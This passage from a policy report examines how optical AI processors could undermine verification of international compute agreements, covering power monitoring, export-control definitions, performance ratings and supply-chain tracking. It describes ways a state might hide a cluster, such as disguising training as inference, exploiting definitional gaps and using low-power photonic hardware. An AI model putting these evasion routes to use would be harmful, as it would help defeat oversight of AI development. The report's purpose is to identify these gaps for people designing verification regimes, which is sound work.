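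Power patterns might also mean something different on optical processors than on GPUs. Companies offer optical processors mainly for inference, so their power readings may rarely show the rhythm of training. But Lumai aims its machines at prefill, and servers that did only prefill could set off an alarm meant for training. Optical machines that pause to load new weights during inference might also produce regular dips in power, which a program trained on GPU readings could mistake for weight updates.

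Recording permitted work on the installed machine would avoid some of this confusion, because the verifier wouldn't need to know what optical computing looks like. It might also reveal a change of hardware, since an optical unit that took over prefill from a GPU would remove a period of high power from the GPU's record. But a sensor on the GPU's cable would not measure an extra optical machine on another cable.

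### Off-chip sensors and the checks that go with them

Current probes and power meters are examples of off-chip sensors, which measure a chip from outside and don't depend on software that the operator controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes three ways to use them, and each needs different information about the hardware:

| Method | What the verifier compares | What it would need to know about an optical machine |
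|---|---|---|
| Count active hours | Hours in use with the hours that the declared work should take | Top speed, and how much of it real work can use |
| Convert power into operations | Estimated operations with declared operations | Operations per joule for each type of work |
| Match patterns | Power over time with the pattern expected from the declared work | Recordings from the same kind of machine |

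Even ordinary chips can run real workloads at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their top speed. Inspectors could check a manufacturer's speed figures by comparing its chips with known ones, or by removing a chip's layers and scanning the circuits. For an optical machine, they would also have to examine the lasers, modulators and converters.

A few power meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each AI chip separately would be more accurate and would require millions of sensors worldwide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes protecting the sensors with tamper-evident packaging and security cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, either of which could supply an undeclared optical machine.

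Scher and Thiergart don't trust power readings on their own. They argue that a state could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% slower, and could easily accept the loss. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the site runs approved work, so that they can record its normal power pattern. If later readings differed too much from that pattern, the inspectors could look at the code again. Kimpson tested this idea.

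They also propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of, for example, 128 chips. That would make it hard for the groups to train a large model together, but it would deliberately leave each group able to run inference, so it would do little to restrain an optical inference cluster.

Both reports pair sensors with reruns, in which a trusted computer repeats random parts of the declared work and checks that the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers exact repetition of inference feasible on ordinary chips. It would be harder on analog optical machines, because random noise changes their results slightly between runs. The verifier would have to accept approximate matches, which would leave more room for cheating. Rerunning the work on GPUs could confirm that the answers were plausible, but would not show how much energy the optical machine needed to produce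 them or how much was left for other work.

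## How optical processors could be counted and traced without power data

Inspectors could count machines instead of estimating operations from power use. If they know each accelerator's performance rating and owner, its low power draw matters much less. For optical processors, this requires rules that define them as computing hardware and rate their performance sensibly, and a way to track them from the factory to the building where they run.

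### Whether current rules cover optical processors

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Inference counts towards this total only when it helps make a new model, for example by generating synthetic training data.

A developer would probably achieve little by arguing that multiplying the brightness of light beams falls outside the Act's definition of a floating-point operation, which is one that involves floating-point numbers. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 let developers estimate training compute in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, average utilization and running time. The other is based on the model itself, usually counting six operations per parameter per training token, so it gives the same total whatever hardware was used.

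US export controls apply to hardware, so their definitions matter more. Entry 3A090 of the control list covers AI chips and rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which the draft treaty also uses. TPP is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

The original entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had a separate paragraph for analog units and listed photonics as an example. It rated analog operations as if they used 8-bit numbers, so the limit of 4,800 corresponded to 600 trillion analog operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that paragraph and three others with simpler wording. The entry now covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units".

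The new wording, read literally, doesn't cover an optical chip with no digital processor on it. A chip with both optical and digital processors is harder to classify, because TPP adds up all the processing units on a circuit and the text doesn't exclude analog ones. Lumai's multiplier sends light through open space between separate parts, so it may not be an integrated circuit. The digital processor beside it is an integrated circuit, but its own TPP could be too low for the rule to apply. No public ruling appears to address any of these cases.

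Other export control entries might cover some optical chips, but less strictly. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists one for integrated circuits that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, with no mention of digital units. That entry restricts exports to far fewer countries than 3A090 does. An older entry covers optical integrated circuits for signal processing, but only if they contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides, so it does not cover a processor that takes its light from a separate laser.

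The newest US rule takes its definitions from 3A090. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that its purpose is to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule covers inference. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

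The license requirement starts at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, which draw less than 1 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite images become useful. The rule relies on exporters and data centers to check their customers, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the building. Two servers that met Lumai's target of 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers would exceed that threshold while drawing 20 kW (calculated for this report). But if 3A090 doesn't cover them, a company could export them without this license.

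The draft treaty has a similar gap. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which they limit to chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced manufacturing processes. Many photonic chips are made with older processes. Their commentary on the treaty is broader and would require monitoring of any chips above the size limit that could train or run AI. A government hiding photonic chips could therefore cite the definition to dispute inspectors who relied on the commentary.

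Scher and Thiergart use the US export criteria instead of writing their own, so their proposal would have the same problem as 3A090. They warn that the hardware used for AI may change. The draft treaty's technical body could propose new definitions to account for such changes, though the United States and China could each veto them. Adding the words "analog or optical" would close most of the gap, but agreeing on how to rate such machines would take longer.

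### Rating an analog machine in FLOP/s

A digital chip's circuits fix the length of the numbers it processes, but an analog machine's precision depends on noise, and its operator can trade speed for accuracy. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, which adds about one bit of precision but makes the machine four times slower. A machine with 4 reliable bits at full speed would therefore have about 5 at a quarter of the speed, and its TPP would fall by more than two thirds (calculated for this report).

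TPP is based on peak speed, so the machine's rating would reflect its fastest mode. That is sensible for an upper limit, but the fastest mode may be too inaccurate for a language model. Inputs and weights can also differ in bit length, as in Brückerhoff-Plückelmann's designs, which use 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. The US formula uses the longer of the two, and using the shorter one would halve the rating.

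Even the number of operations can be ambiguous. Q.ANT's processor performed Fourier transforms in a single pass of light in its November demonstration. Transforming 2,048 numbers takes about 4.2 million multiplications when written as a matrix multiplication, but about 11,000 with the standard fast algorithm on a digital chip. An inspector could credit the optical processor with about 370 times the work a digital chip needs for the same answer (calculated for this report).

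Peak speed also has little to do with decode. Patel and Singh use a formula known as the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and memory bandwidth × operations per byte read.

When decoding 32 requests at once, a server that meets Lumai's target and has 10 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would perform 64 operations for each one-byte weight it reads. It would therefore reach at most 6.4 × 10^14 operations per second, less than a thousandth of its peak. An H100, with about a third of the bandwidth, would reach about a third of that speed. The table, calculated for this report, shows how much the choice of measure changes the rating.

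| Measure | Rating of one server, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Total operations, whatever their length | About 1,000 |
| TPP, if the operations use 8-bit numbers | About 500 |
| TPP, if they use 4-bit numbers | About 250 |
| Decode speed with weights in ordinary memory | About 3 |

The draft treaty uses both of the first two measures. It limits training by 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher, and cluster size by TPP. The last row is closest to what the server could contribute to a reasoning model that writes long answers. A limit of 16 H100s would apply to a single server under the first three measures, but only to groups of six or more servers under the last.

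Some rules already combine speed with memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed US policy on selling certain chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The draft treaty's limit also covers memory, but by capacity instead of bandwidth. Bandwidth is the better guide to decode speed because capacity doesn't measure how fast a machine can read its data.

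A bandwidth limit would work for most optical machines, which read weights and caches from the same kinds of memory as GPUs. It would underrate a machine that kept its weights in the optics. Inspectors could assess such a machine by running the same language model on a sample and on an H100, but the owner of a secret cluster would be unlikely to give them a sample to test.

### Tracing chips to their owners

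Records link most ordinary AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because it assumes a single owner could have all the missing chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, so a company or state could have moved some of the traced chips to an undeclared site.

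Optical accelerators probably don't appear in the count. It covers the leading AI chips, which sell in the millions, while Lumai and Q.ANT are still installing evaluation and research systems. Leaving out so few machines makes no practical difference today.

That would change if an optical machine reached Lumai's target. About 2,000 such servers would have the same TPP as a million H100s, so a count could include almost every accelerator in the world and still miss as much capacity as the bound allows. An inventory would have to record optical machines' ratings as well as their number. It would also need to be more complete than a GPU inventory, because losing track of one server could matter as much as losing track of 500 H100s.

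The draft treaty's procedures could cover optical processors if its definitions included them, since an optical server could carry a serial number as easily as a GPU. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, with the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers 14 days in advance.

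### Memory from three firms, photonics from many factories

Supply tracking is feasible for GPUs because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main bottlenecks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to HBM. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, but still consider monitoring feasible.

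Photonic chips don't need the most advanced factories. The infrared light in most of them has a wavelength above one micrometer, and a silicon waveguide is about half a micrometer wide, so making transistors a hundred times smaller would not improve it. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer that no longer competes to make the smallest transistors, offers photonic processes at 45 and 90 nanometers. Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes photonic chips on still older equipment. These factories mostly serve the market for optical links.

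China has this expertise too. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a chip intended for AI clusters in *Versatile silicon integrated photonic processor*. Most of them work at the National Information Optoelectronic Innovation Center in Wuhan, part of a large Chinese communications group. Their affiliations show that organizations with long experience in optical communications are designing photonic processors, but are weak evidence about mass production, since a laboratory can build a working chip long before a factory can make thousands of good ones.

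US rules cover these factories less closely. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers that export advanced logic chips to presume that each chip falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer is based. But the presumption applies only to logic chips made at about 16 nanometers or below, so a factory making photonic chips at 45 nanometers doesn't have to make it.

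Optical accelerators still need some advanced electronics. Their converters have to be fast and use little power, which favors modern manufacturing processes, and their digital processors have the same needs as other AI chips. Lightmatter's six-chip package contains 50 billion transistors. Monitoring advanced factories might therefore detect the electronic parts of an optical machine even if the optical parts were made elsewhere. But inspectors would have to recognize what the chip was for, which is hard when it has no HBM beside it and few of the usual matrix circuits.

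### What the components would reveal

The table below compares three ways to build a cluster that runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, the highest of the proposed rate limits. The figures are this report's own calculations. They assume that Lumai's target refers to 8-bit numbers, that each Lumai server has 10 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and that Lumai's optical units are as fast as OptiDecode's tiles.

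| | H100s | Lightmatter's processor | Servers that meet Lumai's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators or servers | 100,000 | 1.5 million | 200 |
| Optical cores or tiles | 0 | 6.1 million | 3,000 |
| HBM stacks | 500,000 | not known | 3,200 |
| Power | 100 MW | at least 130 MW | 2 MW |

Nobody could secretly order 1.5 million of Lightmatter's processors, and a cluster built from them would draw more power than one built from H100s, so supply tracking and power monitoring would both expose it. But a machine that could escape power monitoring would also need few parts, which would make it harder to detect through supply tracking. This is the main reason to doubt that supply tracking would be a reliable fallback.

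HBM is the easiest part to track, because three firms make it and nearly all of it goes to AI chips and similar accelerators. It is also scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. An order for 500,000 stacks from an unknown customer would attract attention from the makers as well as from inspectors, but an order for 3,200 would look like it came from a small startup.

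A hidden cluster's HBM needs depend mostly on whether it does decode. To match 100,000 H100s in decode, an optical cluster that reads weights and caches from HBM would need roughly the same memory bandwidth, and therefore about the same number of HBM stacks. OptiDecode's method of halving the cache would reduce that number by at most half. HBM tracking could expose a cluster that runs reasoning models at large scale.

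A prefill machine might avoid HBM altogether. If it processed 500,000 tokens each time it read a set of weights, it would read only about 1 terabyte of weights per second. For LLaMA-3 70B, it would also write about 1.2 terabytes per second of keys and values in 8-bit form. Four large server processors with ordinary memory could handle both (calculated for this report). The owner would have to wait for large batches and would need other machines to generate long answers.

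Designs that keep the weights in the optics also need less HBM, though long contexts still require large caches. Electronic chips from Groq and Cerebras avoid HBM too, but they are made in advanced factories, where inspectors could count them. An optical design that pairs ordinary memory with a photonic chip from an older factory would avoid checks on both HBM and advanced factories, except for its converters and digital circuits.

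Converters are a less promising target than HBM. US export controls cover fast converters only if they have at least 8 bits of precision for analog-to-digital conversion or 10 bits for digital-to-analog. OptiDecode's 8-bit output converters would be fast enough to be covered, but the 7-bit output and 5-bit input converters that worked in Anderson's simulations would not be covered at any speed. Designers also usually put many converters on one custom chip with other circuits, so inspectors might never see them sold as separate parts.

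Lasers and modulators have too many other uses to be a good way of tracing optical processors. With one modulator for each input of each tile, the 200 servers in the table would need about 6 million modulators. An 800-gigabit transceiver, a standard part of data center networks, has about eight optical channels, so the same number of modulators would go into roughly 770,000 transceivers (calculated for this report). A growing data center company could plausibly place an order that large. An inspector who found the order would not know whether the parts were for optical processors or for links between ordinary GPUs.

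Governments set technical limits for such parts. A US export-list update, reproduced by Justia (2020), defines half-wave voltage as the voltage a modulator needs to shift a light wave by half a cycle. But the limits are meant to identify parts with military or other sensitive uses, and licensing records cover only exports. If a state bought modulators from its own factories, the purchases would not appear in another country's licensing records.

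Some optical parts are even more common. Anderson's experiment used a phone display and a liquid-crystal panel, and phones use arrays of tiny lasers to recognize faces. A fast, efficient machine would need better parts, perhaps custom ones. If only one or two companies could make the large, precise panels that hold the weights, those panels would be better to track than the lasers. No such bottleneck is evident yet, because the designs are still changing.

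### Would supply tracking outlast power monitoring?

Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which chip tracking would stop working, because a chip from a monitored factory is still counted in a register however small the building that houses it. They do expect diversion to become easier when a violator needs fewer chips, since a single stolen shipment might be enough. As a last resort, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

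Tracking could be simpler still for today's optical machines. Only a handful of companies offer them, and those companies know their customers. A government could require each company to report its sales, much as the draft treaty would for GPU clusters, even before anyone settles how many H100s a machine is worth. It could also check the reports against deliveries of HBM and digital chips. This would cost little while sales are small, and it would give inspectors a starting inventory before the technology improved.

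The argument is weaker for a state with its own photonics industry. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that secret factories become more feasible as the required technology gets simpler, but they argue that even a simpler factory would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplied. That may be true of a new factory, but a state could use one that already makes telecom chips in the open. Inspectors would know where that factory was, but they would still have to work out that one of its many products was an AI processor.

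Inspectors with access to chip designs and production records could distinguish optical processors from transceivers, since an array that multiplies large matrices looks different from a transceiver. This would extend inspections to factories that current proposals do not cover. The factories' owners would have good commercial reasons to object, because their designs are trade secrets and most of their products are unrelated to AI computing.

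Scher and colleagues would also intervene earlier, at the research stage. Their draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to conceal. That reason applies to optical processors too. But the clause refers to AI chips, so the 28-nanometer definition might exempt the photonic part, although another clause covers better manufacturing of "AI-relevant chips or chip components". A ban would also stop research that could cut the electricity use of permitted AI services, and laboratories working on optical links would still produce much of the same knowledge.

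People can also provide information that doesn't depend on power or parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A cluster of 200 optical servers needs fewer technicians than one with 100,000 GPUs. But it would also need specialists in optics and in the software that divides work between light and electronics, and there are so few of them that hiring them could attract notice.

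Supply tracking is therefore likely to work longer than power monitoring against companies and against states that import their hardware. It is least dependable against a state that can make photonic chips, converters and memory at home. Tracking new production also doesn't reveal machines built before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to find existing hardware by searching for it when an agreement starts. That search would rely partly on power and cooling signals, which efficient optical machines would weaken.
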